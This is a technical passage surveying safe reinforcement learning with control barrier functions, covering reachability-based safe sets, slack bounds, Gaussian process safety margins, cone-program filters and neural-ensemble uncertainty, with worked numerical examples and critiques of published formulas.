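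Robey and colleagues verified every requirement for a system with two state variables, using s = 0.01 and a spacing of ρ = 1/60. Their constraint allowed all states with both coordinates below 1, but the certified safe set was a ring with radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, because the expert had driven in circles. The number of samples needed grows as (r/ρ)ⁿ for a region of diameter r with n state variables. With r = 1 and the same ρ, this is on the order of 3,600 samples for two variables and 47 billion for six. Demonstrations reduce the number of samples by concentrating on a small part of the state space, but only that part is then certified.

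The expert's actions prove that an acceptable action exists, but other actions might be better. *Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (2020), which extends the approach to systems with sudden jumps, notes that testing only the expert's action may be conservative. According to Robey and colleagues, the best demonstrations show how to move away from danger. For example, data from a driver who never comes near the wall provide little evidence about hard braking.

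### Computing the safe set

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability calculates the safe set from a model. Let l(x) be the constraint function, such as the distance to the wall. For each state, the method finds the best outcome that any sequence of allowed actions can achieve:

V(x) = max over action sequences of (min over time of l).

V is zero or positive exactly where some sequence of actions never breaks the constraint. For the approaching car, the best sequence is full braking, and the smallest distance along the way is d − v²/(2a). The calculation therefore produces the stopping-distance barrier without the designer having to work it out, but it uses the designer's value of a, even if that value is wrong.

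*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (2021) contrasts this constructive method with the usual practice of handcrafting a CBF, and combines the two. It multiplies future values of l by an exponentially growing weight, which builds the permitted decay of h into the calculation. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) points out that a filter with the same decay rate and action limits then always has a solution, and still lets the system approach the boundary. Designers can also use the computation to correct a barrier that was handcrafted or learned from data.

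The computation usually runs on a grid of states. With 100 points per variable, a three-variable system needs a million points and a six-variable system needs a trillion. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables on standard hardware. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) adds that the result may have kinks, where the gradient the filter needs does not exist, and uses a neural network to get a smooth approximation for larger systems.

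### Training a neural barrier

A neural network can represent h for systems too large for a grid, but training only encourages the properties that a proof requires and does not guarantee them. A typical loss penalises low values of h at safe samples, high values at unsafe ones, and violations of the barrier condition. The third term is essential because separating safe states from unsafe ones does not ensure that some action can keep the system on the safe side of the learned boundary. Robey and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier method that trained a classifier on safe and unsafe states.

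Even a loss of zero does not guarantee that the barrier conditions hold between the sampled states. The Lipschitz check above would cover those states, but it needs a bound on how fast the network's gradient changes. In 2020, Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for obtaining that bound except further sampling. Many designers therefore start from a barrier they already trust. Guerrier and colleagues describe methods that enlarge a conservative, hand-designed safe set, and one that removes states from the full constraint set until the remainder is approximately invariant.

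Most of these methods use a model to evaluate the barrier condition during training. Reinforcement learning can instead estimate a reachability value from sampled transitions, which suits a system with unknown dynamics. Wang and colleagues caution that this can take more data than model-based methods. Filters built on such estimates kept the system safe in every test in both of their case studies, but the researchers stress that the guarantee for the exact value function does not automatically apply to a learned approximation.

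### Slack and the enlarged safe set

If h is not valid, or if model error makes the barrier condition too strict, the filter may face a state where no allowed action meets the condition. Designers usually add a slack variable ε ≥ 0 so that the optimisation still returns an action:

minimise ‖u − u_proposed‖ + Kε, subject to h(x′) ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − ε and the action limits.

Cheng and colleagues suggest a penalty K as large as 10¹², so that the filter breaks the condition only when it has to. They then prove what remains of the safety guarantee. Suppose that the slack never exceeds some constant ε. Adding ε/η to both sides of the constraint gives

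h(x′) + ε/η ≥ (1 − η)h(x) − ε + ε/η = (1 − η)(h(x) + ε/η).

The last step works because (1 − η)ε/η equals ε/η − ε. The shifted function h + ε/η therefore satisfies the ordinary barrier condition, and the invariant set is h ≥ −ε/η, which is larger than the safe set.

For the cart approaching a wall, with h in metres and η = 0.2, a slack of at most 0.02 per step guarantees only that h stays at or above −0.1, so the cart may enter the wall by up to 10 centimetres, five times the maximum slack per step. Starting from the boundary, h can fall to −0.02, then −0.036, then −0.0488, approaching −0.1. With η = 0.05, the bound would be −0.4. A smaller decay rate η is stricter inside the safe set, but outside it requires only a slower return, so violations accumulate more.

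Continuous-time systems behave the same way. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) simulates cruise control on a road whose slope the controller does not know. The violation was larger on steeper slopes and when the constant that sets the rate of return to the safe set was smaller. Steeper slopes and faster returns both required harder braking.

The bound holds only if the slack stays at or below ε throughout the enlarged set, not just the original safe set. At the outer edge, where h = −ε/η, some allowed action must therefore stop h from falling further. Suppose a wind pushes the cart towards a soft wall 0.2 metres per second faster than its motor can resist. At the boundary, the required slack is 0.02 for each step of a tenth of a second. If the wall's resistance grows steadily and cancels the wind at a depth of 10 centimetres, the bound of −0.1 is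 correct. If the wall offers no resistance, the cart keeps moving at 2 centimetres per step, the slack rises to 0.024, then 0.028 and so on, and the cart passes the limit after five steps. A designer who measured the slack only inside the safe set would have found a maximum of 0.02 in both cases.

Zero slack does not show that a state is safe either. The doomed car at 10 metres needed none, because its brakes could still deliver the 3.94 that the filter required. Frequent slack is a useful warning sign when testing a filter, but if the barrier is invalid, slack may appear only after the system can no longer be kept safe.

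### The first action

An agent with a valid h still needs to know what its actions do. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives the basic rule for an agent with incomplete knowledge: an action counts as safe only if every outcome the agent has not ruled out lies in the safe set. An agent that knows nothing about the dynamics cannot rule out any outcome, so it cannot certify a first action as safe, and it cannot learn without acting.

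Consider the system x′ = ax + bu, where x must stay between −1 and 1 and currently equals 0.5. If a and b could be any numbers, then for every u there is some pair that sends x′ out of bounds. If the designer knows that a lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and b between 0.5 and 1.5, every u from −0.93 to 0.26 is safe for the next step. The agent can try one of these values and use the result to narrow the ranges for a and b.

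Partial knowledge of the system may not be enough to keep it safe. If a = 1.2, x = 0.9 and b is either 1 or −1, doing nothing takes x to 1.08, and any push raises x even further for one of the two values of b. *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2024) calls an initial range infeasible if no controller, however it adapts, can be safe with high probability for every system in the range. According to the paper, earlier work assumed enough prior information without quantifying how much an agent needs.

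A nominal model can supply such information if it comes with an error bound that holds before the agent has any data. If the bound is too small, the filter may accept unsafe actions, and if the bound is too large, the filter may reject every action.

Many methods assume a known safe starting region. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) notes that without one, the agent would have no known safe place to begin, but a single safe resting state can be enough. The agent then expands the region as it learns, but it may be unable to reach another safe region if only unsafe or uncertain states lie between them. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) points out that no algorithm can guarantee finding safe policies cut off in this way, because it would have to execute policies that might be unsafe.

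A cautious backup policy can take over when the model is too uncertain. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) examines what happens when this policy is worse than assumed and has a higher safety cost than the best policy. Its algorithm then converges to the best policy it can reach safely with that backup, though that policy may be worse than the true optimum. The algorithm may also switch to the backup during a safe manoeuvre because it has not yet established that the manoeuvre is safe.

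A simulator is a safe place to train such a backup policy. Guerrier and colleagues describe one approach that trains it together with a task policy and a network that chooses between them, then fine-tunes them in a controlled setting before real use. But if the simulated brakes achieve 5 and the real ones 4, the agent will have learned to stop in the simulator from states where it would crash in reality.

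Designers can also use old data from a human operator or an existing controller. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) computes a barrier from recorded single steps, ideally with several actions tried at each state. It needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need a known Lipschitz constant for the dynamics. If the constant is 2 and a recorded step led to a state 0.3 inside the boundary, any state and action within a combined distance of 0.15 from the recorded ones also leads to a safe state, because the outcome can differ by at most 2 × 0.15 = 0.3.

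The paper calls the assumption reasonable because many methods estimate the constant from data. However, the steepest change in a noise-free data set can only equal or underestimate the true maximum. For instance, data from gentle braking does not show when the tyres begin to slide. The designer therefore has to add a safety margin, and choosing its size again requires knowledge from outside the data.

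### Exploring in simulation while the real system stays safe

In *Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions*, Cohen and Belta (2022) let the agent explore in a model it fits during operation. The task is to bring the state to the origin with the least total cost. They assume that g is known and that the drift f is a weighted sum of chosen functions with unknown weights, up to a bounded error.

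Their safeguard is a formula and not an optimisation problem. It starts from a function b that grows without limit at the boundary, such as 1/h, and defines

B(x) = (b(x) − b(0))².

B is zero at the origin, so the safeguard does not disturb the system once it has reached the target. The executed action is the learned policy's action plus a push −c·g(x)ᵀ∇B(x)ᵀ, where c is a positive constant. In the full scheme, the push also accounts for the cost of each action.

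The drift can increase B at a rate proportional to the size of ∇B, but the push decreases B at a rate proportional to the square of that size. Near the boundary, ∇B becomes so large that the push outweighs any bounded drift. The system therefore stays safe even if the agent's estimates of f are poor. In earlier methods that placed a barrier term in the cost, safety depended on the learning converging.

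The safeguard overcomes the cold start by assuming unlimited actions. For h = 1 − x, ẋ = f + u and c = 0.001, its push holds the system at h = 0.097 if the drift near the boundary is 2, and at h = 0.021 if the drift is 200. This works without knowledge of the drift, but countering a drift of 200 takes a push of 200. An actuator limited to 5 could not hold the system against a drift of 6. The proof also requires the action to affect h directly near the boundary, so it does not cover a position limit when the action is a force.

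A safe trajectory may visit too few states to teach the agent a good policy. At every moment, the algorithm therefore also picks simulated states near the real one and computes the Bellman error there:

δ = ∇V̂·(f̂ + gk̂) + r.

V̂ estimates the total future cost, f̂ is the estimated drift, k̂ is the learned policy and r is the current rate of cost. If V̂ and k̂ are optimal and the model is exact, the future cost falls at rate r and the error δ is zero. The algorithm adjusts V̂ and k̂ to bring δ closer to zero. The safeguard's push distorts δ on the real trajectory, but the algorithm leaves the push out at the simulated points and so learns the policy for the original task.

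Cohen and Belta prove that the errors in the weights and the distance from the target eventually stay within a bound if the data are varied enough and several inequalities hold. They acknowledge that nobody can check all of these conditions in advance, but safety does not depend on them.

In their main simulation, the system has two state variables and three unknown drift weights. With a convex safe set, the safeguarded agent reached the target without leaving the set. The same agent without the safeguard also reached the target, but left the set several times. An agent with the barrier in its cost function also left the set at first, and learned a safe policy only later. The safeguarded agent also stayed inside a second, nonconvex safe set.

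This example breaks one of the paper's assumptions, because g is zero wherever the second variable is zero. At the boundary point (1, 0), the action has no effect, and the system stays safe only because the drift raises h at a rate of 0.6. Cohen and Belta allow for such points if b is a valid CBF, but checking this requires knowing the drift, which the agent is supposed to lack.

Their other simulation has known dynamics and a round obstacle between the robot and its target. With a fixed optimal policy, the robot got stuck behind the obstacle because the policy's command and the safeguard's cancelled out. The learning agent also got stuck there at first, but its weights kept changing until its policy steered it around the obstacle.

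The agent practices choosing actions at the simulated states but gains no new information about the drift f from them, because it estimates the weights only from the real trajectory. In the main simulation, the chosen functions could represent the drift exactly, so once the agent had the three weights, it could predict the drift everywhere. If the functions fit only approximately, the estimate could be accurate along the trajectory but wrong at the simulated states. The policy would then perform worse, although the safeguard would still work.

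## Learning the dynamics with Gaussian processes

Cohen and Belta's agent has to estimate only a few weights, because the designer has chosen functions that can represent the drift. Without such functions, the designer needs a more flexible estimate and a measure of how wrong that estimate may be in states the agent has rarely visited, both of which Gaussian process regression provides.

### Gaussian process regression

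A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, under which the function's values at any finite list of states follow a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses a prior mean, usually zero, and a kernel k(s, s′), which is the covariance between the values at two states s and s′. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(s, s′) = v² exp(−‖s − s′‖²/(2ℓ²)).

Here v is the typical size of the function's values, and the length scale ℓ is the distance over which they stay similar.

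Suppose the agent has measured the function at N states, with noise of variance σ_n². Let y be the list of measurements, K the N × N matrix of kernel values between the measured states, and k_*(s) the list of kernel values between a new state s and the measured ones. The prediction at s is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

μ(s) = k_*(s)ᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y,

σ²(s) = k(s, s) − k_*(s)ᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹k_*(s).

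The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance σ² starts at v² and falls as data accumulate near s. It represents epistemic uncertainty, while σ_n² represents noise. The formula for σ² does not contain y, so the variance depends on where the agent measured but not on the values it found. A surprising measurement shifts the mean but does not widen the interval around it, unless the designer re-estimates v and ℓ.

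Inverting the matrix takes on the order of N³ operations, so ten times as much data means a thousand times as much work.

### A margin that shrinks with data

Cheng and colleagues add an unknown term d to the nominal model:

s′ = f̂(s) + ĝ(s)u + d(s).

Their method has three steps:

1. After each transition, compute the residual s′ − f̂(s) − ĝ(s)u, which is a noisy measurement of d(s).
2. Between rounds of policy training, refit a Gaussian process to the residuals, with one mean and one standard deviation for each state variable.
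3. At every time step, filter the proposed action with the learned mean and a margin.

For a barrier that is linear in the state, h(s) = pᵀs + q, the filter's constraint is

pᵀ(f̂(s) + ĝ(s)u + μ(s)) + q − k_δ|p|ᵀσ(s) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε,

where ε is the slack and k_δ sets the confidence level, with k_δ = 2 for about 95%. The term k_δ|p|ᵀσ(s) is the margin. It adds up the possible errors in all the state variables as if each were at its worst. For a gap between two cars whose predicted positions each have a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the margin is 2 × (5 + 5) = 20 centimetres. Independent errors would rarely add up like this, so the margin is then cautious.

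The pendulum example, in which the nominal model has the wrong mass and length, shows the effect of data. At an angle of 0.9 and a speed of 0.5, the nominal model predicts a next angle of 0.9460 with zero torque, and the barrier condition allows at most 0.95. The true residual is 0.0084. In this example, the agent models the residual with a Gaussian process over the angle alone, with v = 0.01, ℓ = 0.5 and σ_n = 0.001, and measures the residual at zero torque.

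| Angles measured so far | Estimated residual at 0.9 | Margin | Highest torque the filter accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0200 | −5.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.0025 | 0.0159 | −5.3 |
| 0.4 and 0.7 | 0.0071 | 0.0056 | −3.2 |
| 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.0082 | 0.0019 | −2.2 |

A measurement at the state itself removes most of the remaining margin, but one a full length scale away barely helps. With an exact estimate of the residual and no margin, the limit would be −1.6, while the true limit is −0.58. The filter would still be too strict because the nominal model gives the motor little more than a third of its real effect, and d(s) does not correct this error.

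A wide margin can also leave the filter without a solution. At a speed of 1 with no data, the filter requires a torque of −15.0, the most the motor can supply. At any higher speed, the filter needs slack.

To limit the computation needed for the matrix inversion, Cheng and colleagues keep only the latest batch of about 1,000 data points. If the agent stays away from a region long enough, the batch no longer contains data from it, so the estimate there returns to the nominal model and the margin widens again. *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling* (2025) instead adds each new measurement as it arrives and removes selected old ones. Its recursive update takes on the order of N² operations, which for 1,000 points is roughly a million, compared with a billion for a full matrix inversion.

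### Two simulated tasks

Cheng and colleagues tested the filter with two standard model-free algorithms, trust region policy optimization (TRPO) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). In the pendulum task, the angle must stay between −1 and 1 radian. Both algorithms violated this limit severely during training without the filter, but never with it. Under the first filtered policy, the pendulum rested near the edge of the safe set, because the agent proposed poor actions and the filter corrected them only as much as necessary. By the end of training, the filter no longer had to correct the agent's actions.

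In the other task, the agent controls the acceleration of the fourth of five cars in congested traffic and tries to save fuel. The filter enforces a minimum gap of 2 metres. The nominal model leaves out the car's drag and describes the neighbouring drivers inaccurately, and the simulation adds random noise to every car's acceleration. The filtered agents always kept the minimum gap, while almost all trials without the filter had collisions, even late in training. DDPG failed to learn a good policy with or without the filter, but the filtered version remained safe. TRPO learned faster with the filter, partly because Cheng and colleagues also feed the filter's corrections back into the policy.

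These results show that a poor nominal model with a learned residual can be enough in small simulated systems, but they do not test the stated probability of safety. The theory also assumes deterministic dynamics, and the margin contains only σ(s), so it does not explicitly account for the random accelerations in the car task.

### From one state to a whole run

According to Cheng and colleagues, the filter keeps the system in the safe set with probability 1 − δ if it never needs slack. The proof uses the confidence interval at every step, but k_δ = 2 gives 95% confidence only at a single state.

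The difference is large over a whole run. Suppose a run has 200 steps and only errors towards the boundary matter, which leaves a 2.5% chance of exceeding the margin at each step. If the errors were independent, the chance of never exceeding it would be 0.975²⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The real chance is higher because errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated, but the 95% alone doesn't determine how much higher. If the 200 states were fixed in advance, raising k_δ to about 3.5 would be enough, because the failure probabilities would then add up to at most 5%. This calculation doesn't cover training, because the states in a run depend on the unknown function and training lasts for many runs.

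A guarantee for the whole run needs a uniform bound, which holds at all states at once:

|μ(s) − d(s)| ≤ βσ(s) for every s, with probability at least 1 − δ.

Castañeda and colleagues stress that their own guarantee of forward invariance depends on a bound of this kind.

Such a bound requires a limit on how irregular d can be. Each kernel defines a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a space of functions made up of the weighted sums Σ aᵢk(·, sᵢ) and their limits. The squared RKHS norm of such a sum is Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢaⱼk(sᵢ, sⱼ). The norm is low for a small, smooth function and high for one that rises and falls sharply within a length scale. The designer has to know a number B at least as large as the norm of d.

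The multiplier β then follows from B, the noise and the information gain I, which measures how much N well-placed measurements could reveal about the function. Castañeda and colleagues used an older formula in 2021:

β = √(2B² + 300 I ln³((N + 1)/δ)).

With B = 1, I = 5, N = 100 and δ = 0.05, this gives β = 813. A margin that wide would make almost any filter unusable. Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, use a much tighter formula, which for a single unknown function is

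β = B + σ_n√(2(I + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

With the same values and σ_n = 1, β is 5.2.

If the noise has a known limit, the bound can even hold with certainty. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2024), in *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems*, use one in which, for a single function,

β² = B² + N − yᵀ(K + σ_n²I)⁻¹y.

They describe this bound as more conservative than a probabilistic one. To keep the filter feasible, they shrink the safe set in advance and compensate for only part of the error in the barrier condition.

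All three formulas contain B, which the designer cannot measure directly. Zhang and colleagues suggest estimating it from data, but as with a Lipschitz constant, even noise-free data give only a lower bound. For example, if a pendulum's bearing sticks at an angle between two measured ones, the true norm is higher but the data are the same.

The kernel may also be wrong. *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes* (Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani, 2020) notes that most kernels in use can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set. But the approximating functions may have ever larger norms as the approximation improves, and the true function may have no finite norm. Dry friction, for example, jumps when the direction of motion reverses, so no value of B is valid for it under a squared exponential kernel.

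### Unknown drift without a nominal model

Cheng and colleagues assume a nominal model of the drift and a barrier function supplied in advance. Jagtap and colleagues use a uniform bound to remove both assumptions. They treat the drift f as wholly unknown but assume that g is known.

They measure the drift by running the system briefly from many starting states with zero input, and fit a Gaussian process to each component of f. They then take the largest standard deviation that each component has anywhere in the region. This gives a fixed box D of possible errors that is valid at every state. In the sign convention used here, the barrier must be non-negative at all starting states and negative at all unsafe ones. At every state in the region, some action must also satisfy

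∇h(x)·(μ(x) + e + g(x)u) ≥ 0 for every error e in D.

To find such a barrier, they write h as a weighted sum of chosen functions and limit the actions to a finite list. A solver looks for weights that meet the requirements at a finite set of sample states. A separate check then searches the whole region for a state where the resulting candidate h fails. If it finds one, that state joins the samples and the solver tries again, in a loop that may never end. If it finds none, the candidate is a valid barrier for the learned model and its error box.

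The resulting controller avoids the unsafe states for all time with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, where n is the number of state variables. With δ = 0.05 and two variables, that is about 90%. Unlike a single-step guarantee, this guarantee does not weaken as the run gets longer. Jagtap and colleagues demonstrated the method on a jet-engine example.

The method is conservative because its condition, like that of the first control barrier functions of 2007, never lets h decrease, and because poor measurements in one part of the region widen the error box everywhere. The method also provides no safe way to collect the data, since it needs measurements from starting states throughout the region before it has a controller.

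### When the residual depends on the action

Jagtap and colleagues know g, so they can subtract the action's exact effect, whereas Cheng and colleagues can subtract only its nominal effect. In Cheng and colleagues' pendulum, the residual at an angle of 0.9 is 0.0084 + 0.0048u, which ranges from −0.063 to 0.080 as the torque u goes from −15 to 15. Their d(s) can't represent this variation because it depends only on the state.

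Suppose the agent has always pushed back with a torque of −5 at this angle, so the residual has always been −0.0154. After many measurements, the Gaussian process predicts this value with almost no uncertainty, and at a speed of 0.5 the filter accepts any torque up to about 7. If a new policy proposes 7, the pendulum goes to 1.007 radians and leaves the safe set. More data at the old torque would only shrink the margin around the wrong value.

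If the torques in the data vary, the regression treats the variation as noise and learns an average. The margin again shrinks with more data, but the error for a particular torque does not. The published experiment did not expose this problem because the pendulum stayed safe. The problem does not affect the fourth car's own dynamics, because the nominal model omits drag but represents the effect of acceleration correctly.

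The repair is to learn a function of both state and action, with a kernel that reflects the control-affine structure. Castañeda and colleagues apply this in 2021 to the error Δ(x, u) in the predicted rate of change of h. Its kernel is

k_c((x, u), (x′, u′)) = k₀(x, x′) + Σᵢ uᵢkᵢ(x, x′)uᵢ′.

The kernel k₀ describes the error in the drift, and each kᵢ describes the error in the effect of one component of the action. If the agent collects a measurement at zero torque, the terms in the sum vanish, so the measurement contains no information about the motor's effect. With this kernel, the predicted mean is linear in the action and the variance is quadratic:

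σ²(x, u) = [1 uᵀ] Σ(x) [1 uᵀ]ᵀ.

The matrix Σ(x) represents the uncertainty about the drift and the action's effect. The standard deviation grows with the size of the action, so a stronger correction needs a wider safety margin.

### The filter as a cone program

The barrier condition with this margin is

L_f̂h(x) + L_ĝh(x)u + μ(x, u) − βσ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Every term in the constraint except βσ(x, u) is constant or linear in u. The standard deviation σ(x, u) is the length of a vector that is linear in [1 uᵀ]. Requiring a linear expression to be at least as large as such a length gives a second-order cone constraint, so the filter becomes a second-order cone program. This is harder to solve than a quadratic program but still convex, so a solver can find the best action without getting stuck at a local optimum. Castañeda and colleagues report that solving it is fast enough for real-time control.

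Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, arrive at the same kind of program by learning f and g together. They give all the entries of f and g a joint distribution with a simplified covariance, so learning from N measurements requires inverting an N × N matrix. With n state variables, a more flexible model would require inverting an nN × nN matrix, which takes 64 times as much work when n = 4. Their filter requires the barrier condition to hold with a chosen probability, which sets the margin. The margin is 2.33 standard deviations at 99% and zero at 50%, where the program reduces to the ordinary quadratic one.

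The paper also calculates how long the controller can safely hold an action before computing a new one. The filter requires the barrier condition to hold with a surplus ζ, and a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics limits how fast that surplus can shrink. If ζ is 0.1 and all the rates in the formula are 1, the controller can hold the action for about 0.05 seconds. This calculation covers the time between samples, which the discrete-time barrier condition does not address.

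However, the chosen probability applies to each such interval separately. At 99% per interval, the failure probabilities over 1,000 intervals add up to 10, which is above 1 and so doesn't limit the chance of a failure during the run. The probability is also taken over systems drawn from the prior distribution. Dhiman and colleagues leave an RKHS-based version for a fixed, unknown system to future work.

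### When the cone program has a solution

The pendulum shows how uncertainty about the motor can defeat the filter. At an angle of 0.9 and a speed of 0.5, let the estimates of gravity and the motor be exactly right, and let the margin for the drift be 0.002. A torque of size v that pushes back passes the filter if

0.025 − 0.0294 + 0.0075v ≥ √(0.002² + (rv)²),

where r is the margin for each unit of torque.

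| Margin r per unit of torque | Smallest torque that passes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 |
| 0.003 | 1.1 |
| 0.006 | 3.0 |
| 0.007 | 8.8 |
| 0.008 | None |

Once r exceeds the estimated effect of 0.0075, pushing harder adds more uncertainty than expected benefit, and no torque passes.

For several actuators, let w(x) be the estimated effect of the action on h, and let Σ̄(x) be the part of Σ(x) that concerns the action. Castañeda and colleagues look at the smallest eigenvalue λ of the matrix

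β²Σ̄(x) − w(x)w(x)ᵀ.

If λ is negative, the estimated effect exceeds its uncertainty in some direction, and the corresponding eigenvector gives that direction. The criterion does not account for action limits. For example, with r = 0.0074, λ is negative, but the required torque is 44 and the pendulum's motor can supply at most 15.

*Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions* (2022), the revised version of Castañeda, Choi and colleagues' online-learning paper, describes a controller that keeps λ negative by collecting data before an emergency. Otherwise, a car on an open road would collect little data about its brakes. "Recursively feasible" means the filter continues to have a solution at later steps. While λ is below a threshold slightly under zero, the controller uses the cone program and adds a measurement at regular intervals. When λ reaches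 the threshold, the controller takes an action in the backup direction, records the response and updates the Gaussian process. The new measurement reduces the uncertainty in that direction and makes λ more negative again.

They tested this on the simulated car from their 2021 paper, starting at 20 metres per second and 100 metres behind a slower car, with no prior data. The car braked briefly several times while the road ahead was still clear, and the data from this braking kept it safe when it caught up with the slower car. When the controller took measurements only at regular intervals, λ became positive, the program had no solution when the car had to slow down, and the car violated the time gap. With an informative data set from the start, the controller did not need to brake early to collect data.

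The proof of forward invariance assumes that λ is negative at the start, which requires either a good nominal model or a few measurements near the initial state. It also assumes that the action affects h directly at every state and that the estimated effect is never zero. It further assumes that the test action can be as large as necessary to reduce the uncertainty, so it does not cover a motor or brake with a fixed limit.

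### Exploring after the filter fails

Capone and colleagues allow bounded actions and start with no data, no nominal model and no backup controller. They assume that at every state, some allowed action satisfies the barrier condition with a surplus of at least ξ, but the agent does not know which one.

For each action, the Gaussian process gives a lowest and a highest plausible rate of change of h. The filter accepts an action if its lowest plausible rate is at least −α(h) + ξ/2. When no action passes, the controller applies the one with the highest plausible rate, measures the result and updates the model. It repeats this until the filter can accept an action again.

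The search ends if the uniform bound holds. The action with surplus ξ then has a highest plausible rate of at least −α(h) + ξ, so the chosen action does too. If the chosen action's lowest and highest plausible rates differ by at most ξ/2, its lowest plausible rate is at least −α(h) + ξ/2, and the filter accepts it. If they differ by more, measuring the action provides substantial information about the dynamics. Total information gain grows slowly with the number of measurements, so only a limited number of measurements can be this informative.

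The agent therefore does not certify its first action as safe. It relies on starting far enough inside the safe set to finish exploring before it can reach the boundary. This requires a known limit on how fast the state can change, and fast enough sampling. The theoretical bound on the number of measurements can be very large. It is about 11,500 for β = 5, ξ = 1, a total information gain of 10, a noise level of 1 and an h with slope at most 1. If the system could reach the boundary within a second, each measurement would have to take less than a tenth of a millisecond. Halving the surplus would quadruple the bound, even if β and the information gain stayed the same.

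In simulations of cruise control and a quadcopter, Capone and colleagues kept the system safe without any initial data. They know of no earlier learning-based method that proves safety under these conditions. But the designer still has to supply the RKHS bounds, the speed limit and the surplus ξ. The surplus depends on how strong the actuators are, so setting it requires the same kind of knowledge as setting the braking limit in a hand-built barrier.

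## Neural ensembles, lifted linear models and calibrated margins

Gaussian process regression is too slow for very large data sets, such as the million transitions that a simulated walking robot with 17 state variables can produce in one training run. Neural networks can learn from all of these transitions, and linear regression on a transformed state takes less computation than they do. But neither method provides an error estimate that can be used directly in the barrier condition, so the designer has to build the margin separately.

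### Two kinds of error in an ensemble

*CAPSULE* (Narava, Verma and colleagues, 2026) trains several neural networks on the same recorded transitions. Network k predicts the change in the state as a normal distribution with mean f̂ₖ(s) + ĝₖ(s)u and standard deviation σₖ(s). The mean is linear in the action, so the filter is still a quadratic program when the barrier is linear.

For one state variable, training such a network means minimising the average over the data of

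(error)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ².

A larger σ reduces the first term and increases the second, so the best σ at each state is the typical size of the error there. With plenty of data, this σ estimates the aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that more data does not remove.

The networks in an ensemble start from different random weights, so their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce. This disagreement reflects epistemic uncertainty. The total variance of the ensemble's prediction is the average of the variances the networks predict plus the variance of their predicted means.

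Suppose five networks predict that a robot's next speed will be 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 metres per second, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise contributes 0.05² = 0.0025 to the variance and the disagreement between the networks contributes 0.02, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic. The total variance is 0.0225, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15.

Disagreement is a warning sign, but its absence doesn't guarantee an accurate prediction, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. If all the data was recorded on a dry floor, all five networks may agree on the wrong speed for a wet one.

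### The margin printed in CAPSULE

Narava and colleagues say their ensemble captures the total uncertainty, but their formula for σ̄ only averages the networks' noise estimates. In the example it gives 0.05, a third of the correct value, and it would still give 0.05 if the five predictions ranged from 0 to 4.

The filter then subtracts a multiple p of σ̄ from the predicted state:

h(s + f̄(s) + ḡ(s)u − pσ̄(s)) ≥ (1 − η)h(s) − ε.

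Subtracting the margin from the predicted state is cautious for a lower limit, such as a minimum height, because it lowers the predicted height. For an upper limit on speed, with h = v_max − v, it has the opposite effect because it lowers the predicted speed. If p = 2, the five networks' mean of 2.0 becomes 1.9, so with η = 1 the filter accepts the action under a limit of 1.95, even though the mean prediction exceeds that limit. A correct two-sigma margin would require a limit of at least 2.3. Cheng and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting the margin from h instead.

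The printed loss function has a smaller error. It contains log σ² where the normal distribution gives ½ log σ², and for a single state variable this makes the σ that minimizes the loss about 29% too small.

All three points concern the formulas as printed. The paper mentions no code release, so it is unclear whether the experiments used the same formulas.

In the experiments, three simulated robots (the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker and HalfCheetah) run as fast as possible without exceeding a speed limit. The printed margin loosens upper limits such as this one. Narava and colleagues pretrained the ensemble on 1 million transitions, then trained the agent for 1 million steps with each of five random seeds. They compared it with three constrained methods, including Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, and set those methods' cost budgets to zero.

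The paper plots its results as curves and gives no table of numbers. CAPSULE had the fewest violations on Hopper and fewer than the baselines on the other two robots. Its returns were comparable to theirs, though Lagrangian TRPO got higher returns on Hopper and Walker by exceeding the limit more often. Every method had many violations on HalfCheetah because an episode continues after the robot falls over or exceeds the limit.

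If the code used the margin as printed, the barrier condition reduced violations despite the margin. The curves also come from separate evaluation episodes, so they omit violations during exploration and in the pretraining data, which must include fast running for the model to predict speeds near the limit.

### Checking each model instead of the average

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also use an ensemble, but check the barrier condition with one network's prediction at a time. If network e predicts a next state with mean μₑ and covariance Σₑ, and L is a Lipschitz constant of h, the condition is

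h(μₑ) − L√(tr Σₑ) ≥ (1 − η)h(s).

The square root is the overall size of the predicted noise. The planner simulates each candidate action sequence with many particles, choosing a network at random for each particle at every step. It rejects the sequence if any particle fails the check.

Disagreement between networks therefore makes the filter stricter. In the speed example with η = 1, the network that predicts 2.2 passes only if the limit is at least 2.25. A check can miss this network if no particle picks it, but with 20 particles the chance of that at the first step is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%.

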